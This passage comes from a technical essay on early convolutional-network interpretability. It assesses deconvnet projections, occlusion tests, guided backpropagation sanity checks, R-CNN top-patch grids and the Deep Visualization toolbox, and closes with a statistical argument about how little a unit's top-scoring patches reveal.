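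The pictures also played a part in the 2013 ImageNet contest, though their contribution is harder to measure. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists one entry from Zeiler and Fergus, with a top-5 error of 13.5%, and another from Zeiler alone under the name of his company, Clarifai, which won with 11.7%, or 11.2% with extra training data. According to both team descriptions, deconvnet visualizations helped in choosing the architecture, but neither description explains what the pictures revealed or what changed as a result. Both entries averaged several networks. For single networks, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) gives a test error of 12.5% for Clarifai's and 16.1% for the best in Zeiler and Fergus's paper, so the redesign they published does not account for the win.

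The redesign supports the modest claim that pictures of a layer can help an engineer find a fault in it. It doesn't test what any unit detects. The aliasing would have been just as visible and worth removing even if the layer-4 channel that seemed to show dogs' faces had turned out to respond to any pair of dark spots.

### Covering parts of the image

One experiment did provide evidence about the pictures themselves. To test whether the network recognises the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and ran the network again at each position. They recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activity of the layer-5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They also projected that channel to pixels.

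Zeiler and Fergus displayed three photographs. The first shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The strongest channel's projection shows the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the channel's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian" both fell, and if the ball was still visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". They concluded that the network locates objects in the scene and does not just use the broad context.

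In the other two photographs, the strongest channel and the classifier depended on different regions:

- The second photograph has the label "car wheel". The strongest channel responded to the text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended mostly on the wheel.
- The third has the label "Afghan hound" and contains several objects. The strongest channel picked out faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog.

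Zeiler's thesis adds the example of an ambulance image. The strongest channel responded to the front wheel, but the network's classification depended on many parts of the vehicle.

Zeiler and Fergus explain this by saying that the classifier uses many channels. They are surely right, and this limits what anyone can learn from displaying only the strongest one. For three of these four photographs, a picture of that channel alone would have been misleading about why the network chose its label. The car photograph also counts against their suggestion that the projections implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative, since the text activated the channel more than it helped the network identify the wheel.

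A related experiment, which Zeiler and Fergus included in their 2013 text but not in the ECCV version, looked at a whole layer instead of its strongest channel. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye. If the network treats left eyes alike across photographs, masking them should change its features in the same way each time. For photograph i they computed the difference

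ε(i) = x(i) − x̃(i)

where x(i) is the list of features for the original photograph and x̃(i) the list for the masked one. They then compared every pair of photographs:

Δ = Σ H(sign ε(i), sign ε(j)), summed over all i ≠ j

H counts the features whose changes differ in sign between the two photographs, so a low score means that masking had a consistent effect. In layer 5, the average score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. In layer 7, the three parts scored 0.068 or 0.069, too close to the 0.073 for random parts to distinguish them.

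Zeiler and Fergus interpreted the layer-5 result as evidence of some correspondence between the same parts of different dogs. This is tentative because they used only five dogs, and the margins of error for the nose overlap with those for random parts. The score measures changes across all the features in the layer, so the result doesn't require a single unit that detects eyes.

### Did the occlusion test confirm the pictures?

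The channel's activity fell sharply when the grey square covered the region in the projection. Zeiler and Fergus also concluded from this that the projection "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map". They took this to validate their other pictures too, including the main figure and the one showing how features change during training.

The test is evidence that the projections show the part of a photograph that a channel responds to. If a projection had shown the dog's face while the channel was responding to the ball, covering the face would have made little difference to the response. But the test covered only a few photographs, with one layer-5 channel for each, while the main figure covers many channels in four layers.

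Covering pixels is an even weaker test of the contents of the picture. In the seven-pixel example, the deconvnet drew two drops in brightness, a real one at pixels 2 and 3 and a false one at pixels 5 and 6. Suppose we cover pixels with a uniform value of 1. Covering pixels 2 and 3 lowers the unit's sum from 2 to −1, and covering pixels 5 and 6 leaves it at 2, so a small enough cover exposes the false drop. But a cover that stretches from pixel 2 to pixel 6 lowers the sum to 0, which appears to confirm the whole picture, including the false drop.

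The same problem arises with a photograph whenever the square is larger than the details in question. Activity falls when the square covers the Pomeranian's face, so something in that region excites the channel. But this doesn't show whether the eyes and nose, which the projections exaggerate, excite it more than the fur around them. A plain crop of the dog's face would have passed this test as well as the projection did.

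## Does the projected picture depend on the unit or mostly on the image?

A deconvnet picture depends on the unit where the signal starts and on the switches, which Zeiler and Fergus describe as "peculiar to a given input image". If the switches supply most of the structure, the deconvnet would produce much the same picture of a dog's face from any unit whose receptive field covers the dog, even one that responds to something else.

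The seven-pixel image from earlier, [1, 3, 0, 2, 1, 2, 4], sets the switches to 2, 4 and 5. Whatever weights the top unit has, its picture can then contain only three things: a drop in brightness from pixel 2 to 3, one from 4 to 5, and one from 5 to 6. The weights determine which of these drops appear and how strongly. With so few pieces, the choice of unit still matters a lot. A unit with weights [0, 1, 0] gives only the middle drop, which was missing from the original unit's picture. A layer-5 unit in a real CNN adds up a great many such pieces, and it isn't obvious that the pictures of two units will still differ.

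### Choosing a rule because its pictures are clear

Zeiler and Fergus chose their ReLU rule over the gradient's because it gave clearer pictures, and Springenberg and colleagues also judged by eye. But people call a picture clear when it has sharp outlines of things they recognise, and the photograph already contains those outlines. They will therefore tend to prefer a rule that preserves more of the photograph, even if it loses information about the unit. The apparent noise in the gradient's picture may accurately show how the activation depends on the pixels.

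*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the pictures from several methods with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Some of the pictures looked very similar to that output, and those from guided backpropagation and its variants were the closest.

Experiments by Springenberg and colleagues already suggested that the structure in the projected picture comes from the photograph. Without switches, the deconvnet produced nothing recognisable from high layers. They concluded that a deconvnet picture is conditioned on an image and does not directly visualise what the network has learned.

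But that network had learned its weights without pooling, and the control on CaffeNet covered only class scores, not how much the deconvnet's pictures depend on the switches. None of these comparisons kept the same photograph and changed the unit, which is the obvious test.

### The same photograph with a different unit

In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, ran that test. They passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet and stored two records from the forward pass: the switches and the ReLU masks, which list the ReLUs that were active. They kept both records fixed and started the downward pass in three different ways:

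- from the most active unit;
- from another unit, chosen at random among those that gave any picture at all;
- from a random positive mixture of all the units.

Mahendran and Vedaldi did this for pool5 and the class scores, using the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the gradient. The pictures barely differed, especially for the class scores. They concluded that such methods give "poor direct characterizations of neurons, particularly of deep ones".

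This test is the most direct evidence against the pictures that Zeiler and Fergus published, because it used the deconvnet itself and included units from the middle of the network. It was also rather informal, since Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the similarity by eye and their main figure uses one photograph. They worked with a standard AlexNet because they could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's version, and their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the published ones.

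The photograph used with the randomly chosen unit was also not selected for that unit, whereas Zeiler and Fergus always used the photographs that activated a channel most strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi grant that such a photograph is already representative of the unit, so the switches carry some information about the unit indirectly. But this information comes from the choice of photograph, and anyone can get it by looking at the photograph, without a deconvnet.

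They also tested which of the stored records matters most by combining four rules for the ReLUs with two ways of unpooling, either using the switches or putting every value at the centre of its pooling region. Negative signals had to be removed on the way back down the network to recover the edges of the object, a fossil trilobite. The switches made the pictures only slightly clearer. Guided backpropagation without switches still gave a recognisable trilobite, arguably crisper than the deconvnet's. The worry about switches is therefore a little too narrow, since the ReLU masks can also carry the photograph's structure into the picture.

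To measure how much of the photograph the masks and switches contain, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained further networks to rebuild an image from AlexNet's output together with one or both of these records. The error with the switches alone was 64% of the error with the masks alone, and with both it was 54%. The switches therefore contain more of the information needed to rebuild the image than the masks do, although the deconvnet's rule for negative signals does more than the switches to sharpen its pictures.

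Neither record includes how strongly anything responded. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a well-known fact about the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position (its phase). Replacing all the strengths with random numbers while keeping the positions leaves the edges of the original image visible. The switches likewise preserve where things are, and a person can recognise a house from edges in the right places.

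The deconvnet also did badly in a practical test. Mahendran and Vedaldi projected the strongest class score down to pixels for 4,276 photographs and used each picture as the starting point for a program that separates the main object from its background. The program labelled 75.9% of pixels correctly when it started from the deconvnet's pictures, 79.0% when it started from a fixed blob in the middle of the frame, and 82.8% when it started from the gradient. On the overlap between the predicted and true object, the deconvnet slightly beat the blob, at 48.3% against 46.3%, but the gradient reached 57.1%. A deconvnet picture of a class score is therefore a poor guide to where the object is, let alone to which class the score stands for.

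### Why removing negative signals makes pictures alike

A rough calculation shows how two units can end up with the same picture. Suppose that 1,000 paths lead from a unit down to one edge in the photograph, and that each path carries a signal of +1 or −1 at random. The gradient is the sum of these signals, which is 0, plus or minus about 32, so the edge can easily count for one unit and against another. If we discard the negative signals, the sum is about 500, plus or minus about 16, and the edge appears at nearly the same strength in every unit's picture. With only ten paths, the sum would be 5, plus or minus 1.6, and the pictures would still look different.

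This is a simplification, because trained signals aren't random and the deconvnet removes negative values layer by layer rather than path by path. But it suggests the problem should get worse in higher layers, as Mahendran and Vedaldi found.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, went further and showed mathematically that the picture can approach the photograph itself. Their simplest case is a network with one layer of random filters, followed by ReLUs and a layer of class scores. For each patch y of the image, guided backpropagation adds up

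Σ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ · 1(wᵢ · y > 0)

where wᵢ is a filter and vᵢ is the weight that the chosen class score gives to that filter's response. The last factor keeps only the filters that the patch excited.

Suppose, as a small example, that patches have two pixels, the four filters are [1, 1], [1, −1], [−1, 1] and [−1, −1], and every vᵢ is 1. The patch [1, 0] excites the first two filters, which add up to [2, 0], the same patch at twice the strength. With many random filters pointing evenly in all directions, the filters that any patch excites also add up to a vector in the patch's own direction. The weights vᵢ affect this sum only through the average of their positive values, which is about the same for every class. The result is therefore a copy of the photograph, whichever class score is projected back.

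The deconvnet omits the last factor. In the example it adds all four filters and gets [0, 0], and with random weights it gets noise. Nie and colleagues showed that max pooling changes this. The switch sends the signal back to the position where the filter responded most strongly, and the patch there nearly always excited the filter. The switches therefore have roughly the same effect as the missing factor, and the deconvnet also starts to copy the photograph. The copy is never perfect, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this is why deconvnet pictures have odd, texture-like patterns.

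Experiments by Nie and colleagues were consistent with this. With 256 random filters and a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of the cat and the deconvnet produced noise. Once they added max pooling, the deconvnet produced a recognisable cat too. In an untrained VGG-16, a much deeper CNN, both methods reproduced fine details of the photograph. Small filters are important here because fewer are needed to cover all the directions. With a fully connected layer instead, even 70,000 units produced a worse image of the cat than 64 filters did in a CNN.

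These results count strongly against the idea that a sharp picture is evidence of a learned feature, because a network with random weights hasn't learned any. They don't establish what happens after training, when the filters no longer point evenly in all directions. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network copies only part of the photograph. Filters that respond to edges drop the patches without edges, and higher layers drop more, but what is left is still the same for every class score.

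Nie and colleagues infer that the units in the first fully connected layer all give nearly the same picture because the histograms of their weights, two of which they plot, look alike. This step in the argument is weak, since two units can have identical histograms and still have their large weights on completely different inputs.

Their measurements on the trained VGG-16 are better evidence. For each of 10,000 images, they picked two class scores at random and computed the distance between the pictures projected from them. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient's picture changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed.

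The large distances for the gradient seem to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little change in its pictures either. Both findings could be right, because the gradient's picture is a blurry cloud of dots, and the cloud can stay in place while the individual dots change.

Nie and colleagues tested the deconvnet itself, but they started every experiment from class scores rather than from the kind of unit that Zeiler and Fergus displayed.

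### Tests that randomise the weights

Adebayo and colleagues turned the same idea into a general test: a picture that explains what a trained network does should change when what the network has learned is destroyed. They took a trained Inception v3, another image classifier, and replaced its weights with random ones, from the top layer down. They reported that the gradient's pictures changed, but those from guided backpropagation did not, no matter how many layers they randomized.

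In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. Guided backpropagation's pictures did change this time, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, which would look reasonable to someone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet, and they looked only at class scores. Part of their first result was also wrong. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the pictures identical when the early layers were randomised. The corrected result is that guided backpropagation depends on the early layers but not the later ones. This fits an experiment by Nie and colleagues, in which randomising only the first layer of a trained VGG-16 made the picture blurry, while randomising the fully connected layers made almost no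 difference.

Sixt and colleagues tested the deconvnet, among other methods, on 200 images with two large networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared the pictures for the correct class and a random class, and they repeated the weight test. They also replaced the signal at the last layer with random numbers, twice for the same image, and measured the cosine similarity of the two signals on the way down. This similarity is 1 when two signals differ only in overall strength. For the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and most of the other modified rules, it rose to at least 0.99, so two unrelated starting signals produced practically the same picture. The test resembles the one by Mahendran and Vedaldi, who used random mixtures and judged the results by eye.

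Sixt and colleagues also proved that this must happen for rules that multiply the signal by matrices without negative entries. The proof does not cover the deconvnet, whose filters contain negative weights, and for that case they refer to Nie and colleagues. Their results still help identify the cause, because the gradient uses the same switches and masks as guided backpropagation but keeps the negative signals, and it remains sensitive to the class. The switches and masks therefore provide the outlines of the photograph, and removing the negative signals makes those outlines the same for every class.

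A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), describes tasks on which guided backpropagation does as well as the gradient in a modified version of the weight test, so the failure depends partly on the task. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a more general theory that covers guided backpropagation and several related rules, though they do not test the deconvnet. They extend the result about copying the photograph to non-Gaussian random weights, as long as the filters point evenly in all directions.

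They then argue that the weight test is misleading, because random weights still point in all directions and so pass the photograph down. When Zheng and colleagues set most of a layer's weights to zero instead, the pictures lost much of their content. They conclude that the pictures show which information from the photograph the network uses. For example, a trained VGG-16 kept the outline of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it.

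That is a reasonable defence of the pictures as a description of the whole network. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what one unit detects, because a picture can depend on the network's weights and still be the same for every unit in a layer. The failure also remains a standard example in the field. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, uses guided backpropagation to show how modifying the backward rules can go wrong.

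### How much of this applies to the middle layers?

Most of these results concern class scores, but Zeiler and Fergus displayed units in layers 2 to 5. There are several arguments in defense of their pictures.

The receptive field limits how much of the image a deconvnet can reproduce, so a projection from a low layer cannot copy the whole photograph. This limit is the same for every channel at a given position, so it does not help to tell channels apart. In pool5, the receptive field covers most of the image. Pictures from that layer often look more compact, but this may not mean that the unit has picked out an object. Mahendran and Vedaldi brightened the faint parts of one such picture, made with guided backpropagation on VGG-16, and found that the surroundings were still there but fainter. They attribute the fading to the architecture because it also appeared with random weights.

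The occlusion test is also evidence that the picture depends on the unit, because covering the region it shows lowered the channel's activity. But a picture can pass this kind of test without being specific to the unit. Zheng and colleagues explain that, for class scores, the pixels these methods highlight feed many active units, so removing them is bound to disturb the network. Zeiler and Fergus could have tested for this by projecting a second channel from the same photograph of the Pomeranian. If its picture had also shown the dog's face, but its activity had fallen only when they covered the ball, that would have suggested that the pictures depend mostly on the image.

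If the deconvnet simply copied outlines from the photographs, the grass channel's pictures should have shown the objects in the foreground, and they didn't. This is good evidence that at least some layer-5 pictures leave things out in a way that depends on more than position. The evidence would be much stronger if we could see the pictures other channels gave for the same nine photographs.

The pictures depend more clearly on the unit in the lowest layers. Springenberg and colleagues got patterns from their first three layers without using a photograph, so those patterns can only have come from the weights. In each layer of VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues compared pictures from the most active 10% of units with pictures from the least active 10% of those that were active at all. The two groups matched the photograph to clearly different degrees in the lower layers, but the difference shrank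 to nothing in the higher ones. They used guided backpropagation and related rules, and groups of units instead of single ones, but the trend agrees with what Mahendran and Vedaldi saw with the deconvnet.

It therefore seems fair to trust the pictures of corners and colour edges in layer 2 more than the pictures of dogs in layer 5. The deconvnet would probably produce a recognisable dog from many layer-5 units if given a photograph of a dog. The photographs alone are stronger evidence that one particular channel responds to dogs, because the nine that activated it most strongly, out of 50,000, all showed dogs.

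## How were grids of top-scoring image patches made, and what did they show?

The image patches that activate a unit most strongly can also be shown without projections. Girshick and colleagues did this in their report on R-CNN, which appeared in the same month as the deconvnet. Their detector worked well, and they wanted to know what its features were. They treated one unit as if it were an object detector, ran it over a very large set of image regions, and looked at the regions with the highest scores. They proposed this as a simple complement to the deconvnet.

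### The procedure

R-CNN itself finds objects by taking about 2,000 overlapping candidate regions from a photograph, called region proposals, and classifying each one. A program called selective search generates the proposals without reference to any object category. The patch grids reuse these parts of the system:

1. Collect region proposals from photographs outside the network's training set.
2. Stretch or squeeze each proposal to the network's input size of 227 × 227 pixels and run it through the network.
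3. Record the activation of one pool5 unit, at one fixed position in its 6 × 6 grid.
4. Sort the proposals from the highest activation to the lowest.
5. Within each photograph, remove any region that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one.
6. Display the top 16 regions, with the activation and the outline of the unit's receptive field drawn on each.

The proposals came from the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, at about 2,000 per photograph, or about 10 million regions in total. Using test photographs guards against units that respond strongly to certain images only because the network fitted them during training. The network was first trained on ImageNet, and Girshick and colleagues then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the VOC 2007 training and validation photographs. They also checked whether any test photographs were in ImageNet and found 38 near-duplicates, less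 than 1% of the test set.

Because the second step enlarges or shrinks each proposal, a face 40 pixels wide in one photograph and a face 200 pixels wide in another may both fill the whole input. A grid of faces with very different original sizes is therefore not evidence that the unit itself tolerates changes of size. Zeiler and Fergus took their patches from whole photographs, where small faces remained small.

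Selective search is also designed to find objects. On PASCAL photographs, its proposals include a reasonably tight frame around roughly 98% of the labelled objects. The 10 million regions will almost always include a well-framed dog for a unit that responds to dogs, but a unit that responds to the edge between a lawn and a path can only be illustrated with regions that selective search proposed for other reasons.

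Girshick and colleagues chose pool5 because it is the last layer whose units have a compact receptive field, but the field is still large. It is 195 pixels wide in an input of 227, so a unit near the centre covers about three quarters of the input's area. (Their first version gave 163 pixels out of 224. The 163 figure is correct for the fifth layer before pooling, which adds 32 pixels because it combines 3 × 3 positions that lie 16 pixels apart.) The outline on each patch therefore does little to show which part of the image the unit responds to. The part that affects the unit is much smaller, but the grid doesn't show where it is.

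### Removing overlaps and not averaging

Without the fifth step, many grids would be useless. If a dog's face in one photograph activates a unit very strongly, dozens of the 2,000 proposals may frame that face, each shifted by a few pixels, with nearly equal activations. The top 16 could then all show the same dog, and the unit would look far more specific than it is.

The remedy, called non-maximum suppression, is standard in object detection. It goes down the sorted list and rejects a region if its overlap with a higher-scoring region from the same photograph exceeds a threshold. Overlap is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Two squares with sides of 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. With a shift of 60 pixels, they share 4,000 and cover 16,000, so it is 0.25. R-CNN's detector uses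 a threshold of 0.3, so it would reject the lower-scoring square in the first pair and keep both squares in the second.

The suppression works within each photograph, so two people standing side by side can both appear in a grid, and so can two nearly identical photographs of the same scene.

Girshick and colleagues avoided averaging the top regions into a single picture so that any different kinds of stimulus a unit responded to would remain visible. For example, if half of a unit's top regions show a dark spot on a light background and the other half show a light spot on a dark background, their average is plain grey.

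### The six units

The main figure shows six of the 256 channels in pool5, and an appendix shows 20 more units with 24 regions each. Girshick and colleagues selected the six as a representative sample. The six include units that respond to people, text, red blobs and specular reflections (bright glints on shiny surfaces), and one that responds to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

They judged for themselves which units were "representative", whereas Zeiler and Fergus picked their channels at random, which gives a reader better grounds for generalising. The six units are a little over 2% of the layer, and even with the appendix the display covers at most about a tenth of it.

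The first version of the R-CNN report, from November 2013, labelled four of the six units in its figure by their weights in R-CNN's classifiers. R-CNN has a linear classifier for each object class, which multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results. One unit counted in favour of cats, one against cats, one in favour of sheep and one in favour of people. The other two responded to diagonal bars and red blobs. The weight-based labels describe how the detector uses a unit, which a grid of patches can't show, whereas later labels such as "text" describe what a person sees in the regions. The earlier labels also show that the cat classifier uses evidence against cats as well as for them, so even a unit that detected cats perfectly would explain only part of the classifier's output.

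The people unit might have come partly from training on labelled people. ImageNet's contest classes include no general class for people or faces, but "person" is one of the 20 PASCAL classes on which the displayed network had been fine-tuned. Girshick and colleagues have indirect evidence that fine-tuning contributed little to the unit. It raised their detector's mean average precision on VOC 2007 by 8 percentage points, to 54.2%, when they used the last layer before the class scores, but it helped much less when they used pool5. They infer that the pool5 features learned from ImageNet were already general, and that fine-tuning mostly improved the layers that combine them. A grid for the same unit before fine-tuning would have shown whether it already responded to people.

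### Dog faces and dot arrays

There are at least two explanations for the mixed unit in the figure, which responds to both dog faces and dot arrays. It may detect a single pattern that both contain. A dog's eyes and nose are three dark, round spots on lighter fur, so a detector for groups of dark spots would respond to dogs and dot arrays alike. In that case, the label "dog faces" is wrong and "dark spots" would be better. Alternatively, the unit may respond to two unrelated things, in which case later researchers would call it polysemantic.

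The grid can't distinguish between the two, but testing the unit on a few drawings could. These might include three dots arranged like a dog's eyes and nose, the same dots in a row, and a dog's face with the eyes and nose painted over. Girshick and colleagues didn't run such a test or treat the unit as a problem. They reported it alongside the others, and their caption gives dot arrays as an example of a texture that units capture.

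This was reasonable given their conclusion that the network appears to combine a small number of features tuned to particular classes with a distributed code for shape, texture, colour and material. A distributed code represents information as a pattern of activity across many units, so one unit may help represent several things. A unit that responds to both dogs and dots would therefore not be unusual, and the next layer can still tell dogs from dots by combining that unit's activation with those of others.

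The grids support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. A row of 16 people is direct, though limited, evidence that a unit is tuned to people. Another row shows that a unit responds to red blobs, but the grids display each unit separately, so they can't show how units work together.

### Shen and Xue's version

Shen and Xue (2014), in *Do More Drops in Pool5 Feature Maps for Better Object Detection*, adapted the method to display the top nine regions for six pool5 units of a similar network. They scored each region by the largest activation among the four central positions of a channel, whereas Girshick and colleagues had used a single position. They also replaced the proposals with about a thousand random cuts from each object.

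The grids show familiar things such as buses, eyes, dot arrays and glints. But every patch was cut from an object, so the grids were bound to show objects or their parts or surfaces. A channel that responds most strongly to grass or sky would still have produced a row of object parts, and a reader might well have named the channel after them.

Shen and Xue went further than Girshick and colleagues by assuming that each channel corresponds to a concept and that some concepts are "unfriendly" to classification. To find the channels for these concepts, they summarised each channel's activity in every training example and looked for channels whose summaries varied a lot within a class or very little between classes. They then set those channels to zero to see whether detection improved.

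On VOC 2007, training on the edited features gave a mean average precision of 59.8%, compared with 58.5% for R-CNN. Adding the original features raised it to 60.1%. But editing the features at random gave 58.8%, so choosing the edits carefully added only about one percentage point. Shen and Xue also fine-tuned their network on VOC 2012, which has more than twice as many training and validation photographs as VOC 2007, so the edits may not account for all of the gain over R-CNN.

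We can't learn much about concepts from the result either. The method picks channels using statistics of their activity, not the patches, so it would work the same way if the channels had no nameable content. Random editing did no visible harm, which suggests that the layer is quite redundant. That redundancy is easier to reconcile with a distributed code than with one concept per channel.

### Crops and projections

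A crop with an activation beside it records which image region the network received and how strongly the unit responded. It can't be wrong in the way that a deconvnet projection can, but it includes everything in view and doesn't show which part mattered. The reader has to guess by looking for what the 16 regions share. Sixteen photographs of people share faces, skin, hair and an upright shape, and any of these could be the cause.

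A projection is supposed to show what in the crops activates a channel. It may have done so for the grass channel, where the cause is hard to see from the crops alone. But a projection that is wrong misleads the reader, because it shows a false cause in sharp outline.

It is less clear who first displayed such crops. Zeiler and Fergus credited patch displays to Donahue and colleagues in the 2013 version of their paper, but in the version published at ECCV in 2014, they credited Girshick and colleagues in nearly the same sentence.

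The later credit is correct. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) studied whether features from a network trained on ImageNet are useful for other tasks, and they visualized those features differently. They used t-SNE, an algorithm that plots images as points on a flat map and tends to place images with similar features close together, and coloured the points by broad category. The categories were mixed together when the features came from the first pooling layer, but formed clear clusters when they came from the first fully connected layer. Features from the fully connected layer also separated indoor scenes from outdoor ones, although the network had never been given labels for either.

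Each point on such a map summarises thousands of activations, so the map shows what a layer as a whole distinguishes but nothing about any single unit. *DeCAF* also includes a similar map of office products and an illustration of the detected parts of a bird, but no top patches. The mix-up is understandable because Jeff Donahue is the first author of *DeCAF* and the second author of the R-CNN report, and both projects used the same implementation of the network.

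### The Deep Visualization toolbox

In 2015, Jason Yosinski and four colleagues put the competing displays on one screen. Their software, which they describe in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, runs a network much like AlexNet on a live camera image. It draws all 256 channels of the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) as small grey pictures of 13 × 13 activations. When the user selects a channel, the software enlarges it and shows four more things:

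- a deconvnet projection from that channel for the current camera image;
- the nine patches from the ImageNet training set that activate the channel most strongly;
- the deconvnet projections of those nine patches;
- nine synthetic images that activate the channel strongly.

Yosinski and colleagues divide such methods into dataset-centric ones, which need both a network and images to run through it, and network-centric ones, which need only the network. Top patches and deconvnet projections are dataset-centric, while synthetic images are network-centric. They argue that a user learns more about a unit from the displays together than from any one alone.

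The grids of top patches now differed in several ways from one project to the next:

| Source | Images searched | Shown for each unit | Units displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs | 9 patches with projections | Random channels in layers 2 to 5 |
| Girshick and colleagues | About 10 million regions from VOC 2007 test photographs | 16 regions, or 24 in the appendix | 6 selected pool5 units and 20 more |
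| Shen and Xue | About 1,000 random cuts per object | 9 regions | 6 pool5 units |
| Yosinski and colleagues | ImageNet training set | 9 patches with projections, and 9 synthetic images | Any channel the user selects |

### How the toolbox makes its synthetic images

The synthetic images come from activation maximization, which Erhan and colleagues had tried on small networks. On a large CNN, the plain method tends to produce unrecognizable images with extreme pixel values and fine, repetitive patterns. Yosinski and colleagues therefore alternate between changing the image x slightly to raise the activation a and applying an operation r that makes x a little more like a natural image.

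x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here η sets the size of the change. They tried four operations for r:

- shrinking all pixel values slightly, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate;
- blurring the image, which removes fine patterns;
- setting pixels with small values to zero;
- setting pixels to zero if they contribute little to the activation. The estimate of a pixel's contribution is its value multiplied by the gradient there, which approximates how much the activation would change without the pixel.

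They tentatively explain why blurring is needed. The five first-layer filters for the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest edges averaged only 5.4. A second-layer unit can give both groups equal influence only if its weights on the fine filters are about 17 times as large. Small changes in the fine filters' responses then have a much greater effect on the unit, so a search that follows the gradient fills the image with fine detail.

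Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of settings and kept four combinations that complemented one another. Their favourite consists almost entirely of blurring. They chose these settings because the results were recognisable, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their ReLU rule, so a similar caution applies. Some of the images' natural look comes from the blurring and not from the unit. However, the search doesn't start from a particular photograph, so these images can't take a dog's outline from one, as a deconvnet projection can.

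### What the live camera revealed

One conv5 channel shows the value of combining top patches and their projections with synthetic images. Its top nine patches suggest that it detects dog faces. When Yosinski and colleagues ran an image that included a flowered blanket, the channel also responded to the flowers. None of the nine patches contains a flower, so their projections don't either, and anyone who looked only at those would have missed the response to flowers. The synthetic images showed hints of flowers.

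This resembles the unit that responded to dog faces and dot arrays, though it comes from a different network. Flowers printed on a blanket are also small round shapes in a repeating arrangement, so perhaps both units respond to something like round spots. Holding up a sheet of dotted paper while running the toolbox would have been a good way to test this guess.

Another channel had only human faces among its top nine patches, but it also responded to a cat's face and lions' faces, so "face" was a better label than "human face". By moving around in front of the camera, a user could see that the response persisted through changes of size, pose, lighting and surroundings. A fixed grid can suggest this tolerance if its patches happen to vary in those ways. With a camera, the user can change one thing at a time and watch the effect on the response, as Tanaka did when he simplified a stimulus while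 recording from a cell.

The camera also showed, as no grid of patches could, that some layers were steadier than others. When the scene contained none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, webcam noise alone made the network's class probabilities jump around. The fully connected layers were similarly unstable, but much of the activity in the lower layers, including conv5, was steadier.

From sessions like these, Yosinski and colleagues concluded that some layers are "surprisingly local". They found single channels for text, flowers, fruit and faces in the fourth and fifth convolutional layers, where they might have expected a distributed code throughout. They cautioned that not all features correspond to natural parts, and that whether a representation sits in one channel or is spread over several needs further study. Girshick and colleagues had examined nearly the same layer and architecture,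 and placed more emphasis on distributed representations.

The live observations are anecdotes that depend on what the user thinks to hold up to the camera. Yosinski and colleagues found the response to flowers because the blanket happened to have flowers on it. They don't report how strong that response was compared with the response to dogs, or how many of the 256 channels had similar surprises. A user who tries a dozen objects and sees a channel respond only to faces has tested only those objects, most of which were probably chosen because they were nearby.

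## What can be concluded from a unit's few highest-scoring patches?

A grid of top patches shows a tiny fraction of a unit's responses. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a layer-5 channel gives 13 × 13 = 169 responses per photograph, or 8.45 million across the 50,000 validation photographs. They displayed nine patches, about one in a million. Girshick and colleagues displayed 16 regions out of roughly 10 million, or 1.6 in a million.

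These fractions slightly understate the size of the samples, because neighbouring positions in a channel cover nearly the same patch. If we count photographs instead of positions, the sample is still only nine out of 50,000, or about one in 5,600.

A small sample can be informative if it is picked at random, as when a pollster learns about millions of voters from a thousand of them. A patch grid instead shows the most extreme cases, and searching more images makes them more extreme. Yosinski and colleagues searched the ImageNet training set, where a 13 × 13 channel gives about 220 million responses, so their nine patches represent about one response in 24 million. A larger search is more likely to find the channel's best stimulus, but the patches it finds are a poorer guide to the channel's ordinary responses.

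### A unit that responds to two things

Suppose a unit responds to two unrelated things, A and B. Of 50,000 photographs, 500 contain A and another 5,000 contain B. The unit's activations are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 16 for A, a mean of 10 for B, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. The unit outputs zero for all other photographs.

The ninth-highest activation on a photograph of A will be about 20.2. To beat that, a photograph of B would have to lie more than five standard deviations above B's mean, and the chance that even one of the 5,000 does so is about one in a thousand. The top nine will therefore almost certainly all show A, although ten in eleven of the unit's responses are to B. A grid of 16 or 24 patches would look the same, because the first photograph of B typically comes at around 130th place. Further down the ranking, the mix is completely different:

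| Place in the ranking | What the photographs show |
|---|---|
| 1st to 9th | A |
| Around 500th (99th percentile) | B in 63% of cases, otherwise A |
| Around 2,500th (95th percentile) | Almost always B |
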